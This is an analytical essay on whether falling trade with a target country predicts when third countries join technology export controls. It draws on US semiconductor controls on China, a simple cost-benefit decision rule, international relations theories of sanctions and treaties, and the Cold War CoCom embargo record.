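# Does shrinking trade with the target predict when other countries join technology export controls?

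## The claim and how it can be tested

An export control is a legal rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. Governments use these controls mainly to keep militarily useful technology from rivals. The United States has had peacetime controls since the 1940s, at first against the Soviet Union and its allies, and in recent years it has aimed many of them at China's chip industry.

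If Washington forbids American firms to sell China a machine and a Japanese firm sells it a similar one, China still gets the technology and the American firm loses a customer. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, gives these two reasons for coordinating controls with other governments: to keep the goods from being available elsewhere, and to avoid putting the home country's exporters at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Both reasons matter a great deal when a government wants to deny a rival the technology, as in the case examined here, and less when it only wants to signal disapproval.

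The state that starts the controls (the lead state, in most cases the United States) asks third countries to join. Third countries are states other than the lead state and the target whose firms could supply the technology. One explanation of when they agree, the exposure claim, is that they join only after their own firms' trade with the target has shrunk, so that they lose little by joining. If this is right, diplomacy has much less effect than diplomats suppose, and coalitions form late, perhaps only once the target has found other suppliers or built its own industry.

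### How the controls work

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts American export controls by type in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. List-based controls apply to products that the Commerce Department has listed as having both civilian and military uses, and exporters may need a licence to ship them. End-user controls apply to particular buyers, such as the companies and institutions on the department's Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on that list, which includes Huawei. End-use controls depend on what the buyer intends to do with the goods, such as making chips beyond a certain level of sophistication.

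An extraterritorial control goes further by restricting goods that foreign firms make abroad, on the ground that those goods contain or depend on the lead state's technology. The American version is the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. The department counted any chip made with American equipment as American, which covers practically all chips.

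A licence requirement is not always a ban. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on its inquiry into sales of chipmaking tools to China. The lead state can also loosen its controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

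Here, a country joins by adopting its own legal control that matches the lead state's. Its companies can obey the lead state's law without the country joining. When the Commerce Department widened its rule in 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had issued their own controls, but the rule covered tools from South Korea. A Korean toolmaker that stops shipping for that reason has complied with American law, but South Korea has not joined. Countries can also join to different degrees. Dutch and Japanese rules cover many of the same advanced machines as the American ones, but the committee found that no ally restricts all tools and services to the Chinese companies on the American lists.

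### Why a few countries can block a technology

Export controls on most goods would not work because dozens of countries make them, but parts of the chip industry have so few suppliers that controls need the agreement of very few governments. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of suppliers' market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. The most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, score 10,000.

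One government that stays out can also do a lot of damage to the controls. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that the power to withhold an input rises disproportionately as control approaches 100 per cent. The target has almost nowhere else to go at 95 per cent, but at 85 per cent it has a usable alternative and the leverage falls quickly. Their argument is about threats, with payment systems as the main example, and it applies only partly to outright denial, since a small outside supplier may lack the capacity to serve a buyer as big as China. That capacity can grow, however. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, CSIS judged that China, working alone, would probably have needed decades to replace the equipment that American firms could no longer sell it, but as little as a year or two with Dutch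 or Japanese help.

Backfilling is when suppliers take sales that another country's controls forbid to its own firms, and the House committee believes it found this happening. From 2022 to 2024, the three big American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies under US restrictions at the time of sale fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. Over the same period, the equivalent sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm, more than tripled, reaching $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion in 2024.

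These numbers overstate the backfilling. ASML has no American rival in lithography, its main business, so most of its growth did not replace American sales. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms, so its growth is better evidence of backfilling. The American firms also found other Chinese customers. Two of them together drew 20 per cent of their 2024 revenue from companies that were under restriction by February 2025, including those not yet restricted at the time of sale. The share for ASML and Tokyo Electron was 19 per cent. The controls moved American sales from listed buyers to buyers that the government had not yet listed at least as much as they moved them to foreign competitors.

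### The goods in question

Most of the modern evidence concerns chipmaking machines and memory chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Those that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) print the finest patterns and sell for hundreds of millions of dollars each. Machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) are older and cheaper. Some are "dry", while the more capable "immersion" machines put a film of water between lens and wafer. With extra steps and more waste, immersion machines can make 7-nanometre chips, where the number labels a generation of chips and lower numbers are more advanced. China has several hundred DUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expected them to print millions of high-end chips in 2026, so arguments about controls have moved from EUV to DUV. ASML dominates the DUV market too, with Nikon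 and Canon of Japan well behind.

Other tools deposit thin layers on the wafer, etch them away, clean the wafer and inspect it. The main makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Many of these tools are used on both old and new production lines, so it is hard for a government to restrict only advanced chipmaking. Memory chips store data, and high-bandwidth memory is a fast kind that sits in stacks beside an AI processor. The speed at which it supplies data to the processor largely determines how big a model can be and how quickly it responds. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it.

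### What counts as exposure

Commercial exposure is what a country's firms stand to lose in the target. It can be measured for the whole country, an industry, a firm or a single product, and Dutch exposure can look high, low, rising or falling depending on the measure. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines that the Dutch firm ASML sold in 2022 and 70 per cent of those it sold in 2024, by the House committee's count. It bought no EUV machines, because the Dutch government would not license them. China supplied 27 per cent of ASML's total revenue in 2025, according to CSIS in *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

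The exposure claim makes most sense at the product level, because controls remove sales of particular products. But governments may respond to losses at a higher level, since they hear from whole firms and industries, and their finance ministries care about the whole economy. At that level, exposure is better expressed as a share of economic activity than as a sum, because the same lost trade is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. In *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), this base effect accounts for most of the link between size and economic power.

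Exposure also takes three forms: sales to the target, assets in the target, and inputs from it. Samsung and SK Hynix have sunk billions of dollars into memory factories in China that they cannot ship home, as Triolo describes in *South Korea*. South Korean chipmakers also depend on Chinese raw materials such as gallium, and the think tank ITIF argues in *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) that Seoul should treat this dependence as a security weakness.

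Trade statistics largely miss the risk of losing access to an input. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. For gallium in a chip, θ is close to zero, so even a large price rise would barely change the chip's cost, and the import bill is tiny. But China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and a firm that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip at any price. A country's sales to China can therefore shrink while its factories there and its need for Chinese minerals stay the same.

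### Low or falling, "only after" or "more likely"

The commercial explanation confuses how exposed a country is to the target with whether that exposure is falling. A country whose firms earn a steady 2 per cent of their revenue in the target would lose little by joining, even though its trade has not shrunk. A country where that share has dropped from 60 to 40 per cent would still lose a lot. The claim is about shrinking trade, but the reasoning behind it, that joining costs little, depends on the level of exposure. On this reasoning, a fall makes joining more likely only if it brings the level down far enough, or if it convinces the government that the remaining sales will soon go too.

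That second possibility involves expected sales, which sales records don't include. Firms can lose future orders as well as current ones. A ban on a machine that the target has ordered but not yet received costs the seller money even if past sales are zero.

Read literally, the word "only" in the exposure claim means that no state joins unless its exposure has fallen first, or P(join | no fall) = 0. This strict version makes a fall a necessary condition. One clear case of a state joining without a prior fall would refute it, but a state that stayed out after its exposure fell would not, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. The weaker version is that a fall makes joining more likely, or P(join | fall) > P(join | no fall). One state joining without a fall is only weak evidence against this version, but states that stayed out after losing their trade also count against it.

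Japan may be a counterexample. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writes that the United States persuaded Japan to restrict key chipmaking equipment in 2023 after a surge in equipment exports to China. If the surge was in the same machines that Japan then restricted, the strict version of the claim is false, but the weak version could still be true.

### Four predictions

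If the exposure claim is right, the record should show the following.

1. Before a state joins, its firms' sales of the controlled product to the target have already fallen.
2. States whose exposure is steady or rising stay out.
3. Among the states that join, those whose exposure fell faster join earlier.
4. States that have joined resist extending the controls to products that their firms still sell to the target in volume.

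Taken strictly and at the same level of exposure, the first two statements are equivalent, because if every joiner's sales had fallen, then no country with healthy sales joined. Testing them still takes different evidence. Researchers can check the first by looking only at the countries that joined, but for the second they need to look at countries that could have supplied the technology and never restricted it, which are easy to overlook because nothing happened there.

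The prediction about timing fits the weak version of the claim, but a few cases can hardly settle whether it is true. Three countries can join in six different orders, so they would join in the predicted order one time in six even if exposure were unrelated to timing.

Resistance to extension has an advantage over the other tests because it compares products within one country, so the alliance, the government and the legal system stay roughly fixed. Its drawback is that a government might defend its remaining sales whatever had led it to join. Finding such resistance would therefore show that sales matter to governments, which few people doubt, but not that sales have to fall before a government joins.

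### What stands in the way of a clean test

There are very few cases, since only about half a dozen third countries matter in chipmaking equipment and memory. The United States has pressed most of them at about the same time, so the rival explanations (pressure, alliance ties and side payments) vary along with exposure to trade with the target.

A worse problem is that export controls change the trade that is supposed to explain them, and they start to do so before they are adopted. Drafting takes time, and CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the delay can signal to Chinese buyers that they should stock up. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' revenue had grown faster in China than elsewhere even as the rules tightened. It judged the most likely explanation to be that Chinese firms were buying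 ahead of controls they expected. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought.

A country's sales to the target may jump in the year before it joins because buyers expect it to join. A researcher who reads that jump as growing exposure will reject the claim too quickly. After the country joins, sales of the controlled product fall because the law forbids them, and a researcher using annual data and an imprecise start date can mistake that fall for the cause of its joining. Start dates are imprecise in practice. The trade economist Rogowsky (2026) places the informal understanding between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo in January 2023, but its terms were not published, and the Dutch government did not issue its regulation until that June.

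Extraterritorial controls also make the claim harder to test. If American law has already cut off a third country's sales to the target, that country's government may then pass a matching rule because its companies would lose almost no further sales. Trade with the target did fall before the country joined, as the claim predicts, but Washington caused the fall and may have influenced the decision to join more than the market did.

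Shares can also mislead. Suppose a firm's sales to China stay at 36 while its total sales rise from 100 to 133. China's share then falls from 36 to 27 per cent. This counts as shrinking exposure if a government looks at how easily its firms could do without those sales, but not if it looks at the money they would lose. The exposure claim does not specify which measure to use, so a fair test has to report both the value of sales to China and China's share of total sales.

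## When joining pays for a third country

A fall in sales to the target lowers one of the costs that a government faces when the lead state asks it to join. It leaves the other costs where they were, and a government may have reasons to join that have nothing to do with trade. Writing the decision as a sum keeps these apart. The rule below is an illustration invented for this purpose and does not come from any published model. A state joins if

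security benefit + compensation + avoided penalties > lost profit + expected retaliation

where

lost profit = sales to the target × profit margin × share of those sales that firms cannot redirect to other buyers.

A country loses less export revenue by joining if its firms can sell to other buyers, because a machine sold to a buyer in Taiwan instead of one in China earns roughly the same money. The security benefit of joining is how much safer the country's own controls make it. If another supplier would sell the machine anyway, that benefit is close to zero, however much the government fears the target.

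### One state, four routes

Suppose a country's firms sell the target $1,000 million of a certain machine each year at a margin of 30 per cent. They could find other buyers for a fifth of the machines, so joining would cost them $1,000 million × 0.3 × 0.8 = $240 million in profit. The government sees a one in five chance that the target will retaliate and do $300 million of damage, so the expected damage is $60 million. It values the security benefit at $150 million, and the lead state has neither offered nor threatened anything. Joining would cost $300 million and bring $150 million, so the government stays out. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, in millions of dollars a year.

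| What changes | Benefits of joining | Costs of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 240 + 60 = 300 | Stays out |
| Sales to the target fall to 300 | 150 | 72 + 60 = 132 | Joins |
| Order books fill up elsewhere, so firms cannot redirect only 20 per cent of sales | 150 | 60 + 60 = 120 | Joins |
| The lead state pays compensation of 200 | 150 + 200 = 350 | 300 | Joins |
| The lead state threatens a penalty of 400, which the government thinks 50 per cent likely | 150 + 200 = 350 | 300 | Joins |

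In all four cases an outsider sees a new regulation on the same machine, but trade with the target has shrunk only in the case of falling sales. The outsider might find falling sales in sales statistics and full order books in company reports. Compensation is harder to trace because it can be a favour in an unrelated negotiation that neither government wants to publicise. A threat is harder still, since the lead state never has to carry it out if it works.

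The routes can also combine. If sales halve, joining costs $180 million and the government still stays out, but it would now join for a little over $30 million in compensation, down from more than $150 million. So exposure may affect how much compensation a government wants more than whether it joins. A lead state willing to pay can then recruit a heavily exposed country, and a researcher who looks only at which countries joined will find no effect of exposure.

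A state's behaviour after it joins is more informative. A government that joined because its firms had full order books should want looser rules when those orders run out, and one that joined for compensation should lose interest when the payments stop. Drezner (2000) reports that statistical tests have found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of their sanctions. He argues that coalition members backslide when no international organisation holds them to their commitments. One would expect backsliding from states that are still giving up profitable sales, since a state that had already lost its sales would have little to gain by cheating.

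### Dependence on the target

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of why governments fear retaliation. It describes what the economic historian Eichengreen singles out as the "influence effect," in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that its partners would lose more from a disruption than it would. The weaker partners then accommodate it on foreign policy, sometimes without being asked, because they fear losing the market.

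Hirschman's argument resembles the exposure claim, but they lead to different predictions in two kinds of case. In the first, a country's toolmakers have lost all their Chinese customers while its carmakers and farmers still depend on China. That country should now join if exposure in the controlled product is what counts, but on Hirschman's reasoning it should hold back, because China can retaliate against any of its exports. In the second, a country has large sales of something the target cannot buy elsewhere. It would lose a lot of profit by joining, but on Hirschman's reasoning it has less to fear, because the target would hurt itself by cutting off the trade. The Netherlands is close to this position in lithography.

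Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, tested Hirschman's theory against one in which security ties decide how states align. In the rival theory, a patron state protects its clients and expects them to side with it against its main adversary. The paper compared how 70 states treated the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei and found that relying on American security guarantees was linked to rejecting the firm far more strongly than trading with China was linked to accepting it. The result applies only loosely to export controls, because a country that joins them gives up customers, while one that rejects Huawei gives up a supplier.

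Under the rule, a security guarantee can count as an avoided penalty if the client fears losing it, or as a security benefit if the client shares its patron's fears. A researcher could distinguish the patron-client theory from the exposure claim by comparing two countries whose sales to the target changed in the same way over time, only one of which relies on American protection. If the patron-client theory is right, that country should join earlier.

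### Payments and threats from the lead state

Lisa Martin's work on sanctions deals with compensation and avoided penalties together. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) argued that the state leading multilateral sanctions often has to coerce its own partners as well as the target. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explains that the partners would like to let the leader bear the burden alone. The leader therefore links sanctions to some other matter its partners care about, and offers a side payment or makes a threat. Partners give way only if they believe the leader will follow through. They are more likely to believe it if backing down would harm the leader politically, and a leader increases that potential harm by adopting sanctions that hurt its own economy or by acting through an international institution.

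Martin tested this on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures went together with high cooperation. She also cautioned that such data include only sanctions that some state actually imposed. Data on export controls have the same problem. If Washington drops a proposal because an important supplier is sure to refuse, that refusal never enters the data, and third countries look more willing to join than they generally are. The correlation might also arise because leaders accept heavy costs mainly when the danger is obvious, in which case partners might have joined without any pressure.

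Martin's account and the exposure claim differ over whose losses matter. If Martin is right, third countries join after the lead state has sacrificed sales, whatever is happening to their own sales. A state that joined while its sales were growing through backfilling would fit Martin's account and contradict the strict exposure claim.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe how a state can put pressure on others without bargaining with them. They argue that global networks tend to form hubs because each new user gains by connecting where most others already are. Payment messages, for instance, pass through a few intermediaries, and many of the hubs are in the United States or allied countries. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2018 the United States used its position in finance to impose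 Iran sanctions on foreign firms, including firms with no presence in the country.

Their detailed cases cover financial messaging and the internet, not chipmaking. The nearest equivalent in chips is an extraterritorial control. Once one has cut off a third country's sales, joining costs that country little, and the prospect of one can have the same effect. Suppose the government in the example thinks it 70 per cent likely that the lead state will block its firms' sales if it stays out. Joining then costs only the 30 per cent of the profit that it could have expected to keep, or $72 million. The table gives the same figure for a 70 per cent fall in sales, although here no sales have been lost yet. If the government is certain that the lead state will block the sales, the size of its exposure no longer affects the cost of joining.

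One test is to compare two countries with similar sales to the target, where only one country's firms depend on American parts. If chokepoints drive the decision, the dependent country joins first, or its firms stop selling and its government sees no need to join. Farrell and Newman add that, to use a chokepoint, a state needs suitable laws as well as a hub. In their account, the United States could collect information from the internet's hubs, but its domestic institutions did not let it order them to cut other countries off. They also exclude ordinary commodities, which have many suppliers and no hub.

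### Agreements that ask little

A government can also keep its lost profit low by negotiating over what the controls cover. Scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that most treaties ask states to do little that they would not have done anyway. They call the size of the change a treaty requires its depth. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, they measure depth against the position when states signed, or against the trend before that. For example, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those under way. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) also came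 before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

Downs and his colleagues explain the shallowness with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. Each gains by cheating while the other complies, so the agreement holds only if the punishment, a return to high tariffs, wipes out that gain. Cutting tariffs by 5 per cent requires a punishment lasting two periods. Even if the punishment lasts for ever, the deepest cut the two can sustain is about 37 per cent, assuming each values next period's gains at 95 per cent of this period's. States unwilling to punish one another must therefore settle for shallower agreements. By the same logic, a group of supplier states with no penalty for cheating should end up restricting goods that nobody is very tempted to sell.

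The exposure claim looks like a special case of this argument, since a control on goods whose sales have already collapsed requires a country to give up little. But a control can require little for other reasons. Negotiators can exclude the products that sell well from the list of restricted goods, so that a country joins with its trade intact. Sales of the products on the list and just outside it show which is happening. If the exposure claim is right, the listed products once sold well in the target and then declined. If governments choose undemanding lists, the listed products may never have sold much, and the best sellers should be just outside the list.

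von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, shows how hard it is to read the years before a commitment. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a member promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, in data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent. In their last four years before signing, countries behaved no differently from those that had already signed. An earlier analysis had found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. von Stein's model also allows for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and once she did this the signature seemed to have little effect of its own.

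*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputed this in a reply to her article, arguing that a treaty can select states that were already willing to comply and still hold them to their promise afterwards. It also questioned the statistical assumptions behind her estimate. Likewise, evidence that a state's trade with the target was shrinking before it joined export controls would not show that joining had no effect. A legal ban could still stop firms from returning when demand in the target recovered.

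von Stein also considers whether states change early because they already intend to sign and want a good reputation. She rejects this for Article VIII, partly because many countries slipped back after signing, and partly because the Fund usually pushed members to lift restrictions first and only later to sign. With export controls the possibility is more serious. A government that has decided to join can quietly refuse licences for a year before it publishes a regulation, and its firms' sales will fall during that year because of the decision. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know why the sales fell. Orders lost to Chinese competitors would support the exposure claim, but licences that the government refused or told firms to withdraw would not.

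### Why low cost is not enough

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory of environmental treaties, published in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), classifies countries by how much they suffer from pollution and by what it would cost them to reduce it, as a share of national income. Countries that suffer badly and can cut pollution cheaply push for strict rules, while countries that suffer little and face high costs resist them. A country with low costs and little damage is a bystander, and one with high costs and serious damage is torn. If a military threat replaces pollution and lost profit replaces the cost of cleaner technology, the theory resembles the decision rule without the lead state and the target.

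Some evidence supports the exposure claim. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) review their earlier tests and report that their theory fitted ozone policy well, where lower costs made countries more willing to accept strict rules. It fitted acid rain policy less well, where only the countries that pushed for strict rules behaved as expected. When another researcher applied the theory to climate policy, it correctly classified 11 of 24 countries, compared with about eight for random guessing among his three types of response.

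Bystanders, countries that see little danger from the target and have little trade with it to lose, help test whether low exposure alone makes countries more likely to join. In the worked example, if the government values the security benefit at $50 million instead of $150 million, expected retaliation of $60 million is enough to keep it out, even if its firms have no sales left to lose. If the exposure claim is right, bystanders should be more likely to join than similar countries that still sell to the target. If danger is also necessary, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta hold, bystanders should stay out unless somebody pays or threatens them.

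*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* presents a model in which states that expect frequent disputes with a target are willing to start sanctions even when these are expensive. States that expect few disputes threaten sanctions only if they would lose little and the target would suffer significantly. The model covers states that start sanctions to win concessions rather than states that join others in denying a target technology, but it suggests that trade exposure should matter most for countries that do not feel threatened. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, might then join while its sales to China are still rising, whereas a distant European country might wait until its sales had fallen.

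The Cold War comparison *Hard Then, Harder Now* also argues that the United States has more security at stake in its rivalry with China than its partners do, while European and East Asian countries have more trade at stake. Washington can therefore find a control worthwhile that its partners would reject, even if they weigh security against trade in the same way. Some industries in a partner country may gain from controls, however. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries with pollution-cutting technology to sell favoured stricter rules, and a memory-chip maker might likewise welcome a ban on selling tools to its Chinese competitors. The country's total lost profit would then be smaller than its toolmakers' losses.

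### When firms expect to lose the market

A government may act before an expected decline happens. West Germany announced a phase-out of CFCs after its government concluded that substitutes were close to commercially feasible for nearly all uses. Similarly, a toolmaker that expects Chinese competitors to take its customers within a few years might accept export controls because they would cost it only sales it already expects to lose.

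Suppose the firms in the worked example still sell $1,000 million of machines this year but expect sales to fall by 60 per cent each year after that. Over five years they would sell about $1,650 million instead of $5,000 million, so the lost profit would be about $396 million instead of $1,200 million. With retaliation at $60 million a year, joining now would cost $696 million over the five years and bring a security benefit of $750 million. The government does better by joining now than by never joining, even though sales have not yet fallen.

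If the country waits until the start of the third year to join, it gives up two years of security benefit but keeps the most profitable sales, and its net gain rises from $54 million to about $210 million. A government that can choose when to join will therefore tend to do so after sales have fallen, which is consistent with the exposure claim. An expected decline in sales leads to early joining only if waiting would cause a large loss, for example because the lead state's offer has a deadline.

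Firms have the same reason to delay. A toolmaker that expects both controls and local competition can ship as much as possible before either arrives, adding to the surge from customers who are stockpiling. The sales figures would then seem to contradict the exposure claim, even though the expected loss of the market made joining acceptable. Evidence of what firms expected would help, such as forecasts they gave investors before anyone proposed controls. Later forecasts would be less useful because they would already include the effect of the controls.

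Waiting to join until the target has local competitors also reduces the security benefit. Once Chinese firms can make a machine of the same quality, refusing to sell it to China achieves little. A slump in demand lowers the cost of joining without making the control less valuable. When sales fall because the target has learned to make the product, the security benefit shrinks too, and the control may hardly be worth adopting. Researchers testing the exposure claim therefore need to examine why trade shrank as well as whether it did.

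## The Cold War record of CoCom, 1949 to 1994

For 45 years the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). During that time the allies' trade with the bloc fell, recovered and grew, and the same governments repeatedly decided how much of it to restrict. CoCom therefore offers the longest record for testing the exposure claim.

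The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed on the committee's framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, which brought the membership to seventeen.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that CoCom's founders had ever put their agreement in writing. No treaty bound the members, so every decision had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the decisions through its own laws. In practice, a country joined by copying CoCom's lists into its national licensing rules.

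CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear goods and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. It had three parts, and members agreed to sell goods in the first only with CoCom's permission, to sell goods in the second only up to a set quantity, and to report sales of goods in the third.

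A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could request a one-off exception from the representatives, who met in Paris every week. They rarely refused, turning down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale and go ahead regardless, though the OTA heard that this had happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. A country could therefore belong to CoCom and still make many of the sales it cared about, so the length of the lists and the number of exceptions matter as much for the exposure claim as the dates on which countries joined.

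### The founding and the Korean War

In the late 1940s Western Europe traded much less with Eastern Europe than before the war, because the fighting had wrecked a great deal of industry and the new communist governments were turning their trade towards the Soviet Union. This seems to support the exposure claim, since governments agreed to controls when they had little trade left to lose.

But CoCom's founders had been counting on their small trade with the East to grow. According to records cited in Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), American officials planning the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for European recovery that began in 1948, estimated that Western Europe would need to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East during the programme and export a similar amount. Imports came to about $3.8 billion from 1949 to 1952.

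The OTA's figures begin in 1949, so they cover the years in which CoCom took shape but do not show how far trade fell from its pre-war level. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | US economic aid to Western Europe | US military aid | West European exports to Eastern Europe | West European imports from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6,276 | – | 832 | 1,012 |
| 1950 | 3,819 | 37 | 653 | 813 |
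| 1951 | 2,268 | 605 | 746 | 1,010 |
| 1952 | 1,349 | 1,014 | 743 | 995 |
| 1953 | 1,265 | 2,867 | 791 | 909 |
| 1954 | 637 | 2,226 | 974 | 1,039 |
| 1955 | 464 | 1,541 | 1,100 | 1,358 |

Exports to the East fell by about a fifth between 1949 and 1950, but that was CoCom's first year, so the controls may have caused part of the fall. Exports rose by 14 per cent in 1951, around the time the members extended their controls most. The OTA estimated that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951. If shrinking trade had driven the decision, the members should have extended the controls a year earlier or not at all.

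The Korean War also began at about the same time, in June 1950, and in 1951 the US Congress passed the Battle Act, which provided for cutting off American aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. The OTA thought that aid was decisive, and that the enormous economic leverage of the United States over its allies had created CoCom and held it together in its early years.

The decision rule in the previous section gives a rough estimate of that leverage. If West European firms earned a 30 per cent margin on their exports to the East, losing all those exports in 1950 would have cost them about $196 million in profit. American aid that year came to $3,856 million, so Western Europe would have done better to comply if it thought the chance of losing the aid was above about 5 per cent. By 1955 exports had grown and aid had shrunk, which raised the threshold to about 16 per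 cent. The controls covered only some of these exports, so the true thresholds were lower, but the trend is the same.

The political scientist Mastanduno found that American officials mostly chose not to threaten the allies. In early 1950, officials at the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing the allies if negotiations failed, but the State Department opposed this and prevailed. Even the Battle Act let the president continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, though some senators had wanted a version without that discretion.

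Washington used the loophole freely. When an ally sold a listed item, it could approve the sale as a CoCom exception and then cite the exception to justify continuing the aid. Washington never cut off any country's aid under the act, and the OTA concluded that the lack of cutoffs reflected American policy and did not prove that the allies had complied. The act may still have deterred some sales, because the State Department had to publish a yearly report to Congress naming the countries, the products and their value.

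The timing of the controls fits the Korean War better than the threat of losing American aid. If that threat had been the main cause, controls should have been tightest when aid was highest, but total American aid to Western Europe fell by about 39 per cent between 1950 and 1952, while the list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952. Military aid did grow in those years, and the Battle Act made a cut more credible, so aid may have helped. Mastanduno's sources describe American officials struggling before the war to get the allies to put defence ahead of other priorities. In August 1950 the State Department was already discussing how the war had made Europeans more receptive to economic warfare, meaning controls broad enough to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole.

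Fear of the target did not always make governments more willing to adopt controls. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had occupied a few years earlier and which were directly exposed to a Soviet attack, were especially wary of economic warfare because they thought it might be dangerous. A threatened country may want to deny its enemy technology but also avoid provoking it, so the most threatened states will not necessarily be the first to join.

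### The lists shrink, 1954 to 1958

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. Within months Britain, led by Winston Churchill, proposed much shorter lists, and CoCom agreed to them in August 1954. According to Mastanduno, the embargo list fell from 270 items to 167, the list of goods with quantity limits from 80 to 23, and the watch list from 124 to 62. The total fell by nearly half, from 474 items to 252.

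The OTA attributed the change partly to the easing of tension after Korea and partly to European pressure for more trade with the East. West European exports to the East rose by 39 per cent between 1953 and 1955, but annual figures cannot separate the growth before the August 1954 cuts from the growth after them. The exposure claim fits this episode, because a recovering market would give the allies less reason to accept controls. But American aid halved over the same two years, and the military threat seemed to recede. In the decision rule, the security benefit and the penalty for leaving both fell while the lost profit rose. All three changes pushed governments towards looser controls, so we cannot tell from this episode which of them mattered.

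The United States had its own reasons to agree. It already controlled 113 items that CoCom did not. Keeping a much longer list than its allies would have forced it to restrict exports to Western Europe too, to stop the goods from being resold further east. Washington therefore cut its list to roughly match CoCom's, and in return the other members tacitly agreed to enforce the remaining controls better.

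During the Korean War the allies set up a second committee, ChinCom, which applied stricter controls to China than CoCom applied to the Soviet Union. This "China differential" was hard to defend once the war was over, since China could in principle get the goods through Moscow. It was also costly for Britain and Japan, the two members with the greatest interest in the Chinese market. Britain governed Hong Kong, which depended on trade with the mainland, and China had been one of Japan's biggest markets before the Second World War. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union, and Japan and others soon followed. ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body that year.

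Britain and Japan wanted to regain a market that their own controls had helped to close. Their sales to China in the mid-1950s were low, so current trade would have predicted little resistance to the controls from either. Expected sales better explain their behaviour, as well as the American estimates for the Marshall Plan years. Britain's move also made it harder for other countries to keep their controls, because keeping a control that Britain had dropped would have lost Japanese firms sales without denying China much.

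In 1958 the members cut the embargo list again, from 181 items to 118. By the mid-1960s it had grown back to roughly 150 to 160 items, where it stayed until at least 1976, and members relied on exceptions for flexibility instead. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. The United States submitted about half the requests, mostly for computers, where it led the world. It wanted the strictest embargo, but its firms asked for exceptions most often, which made its allies suspicious.

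### What members did when sales were at stake

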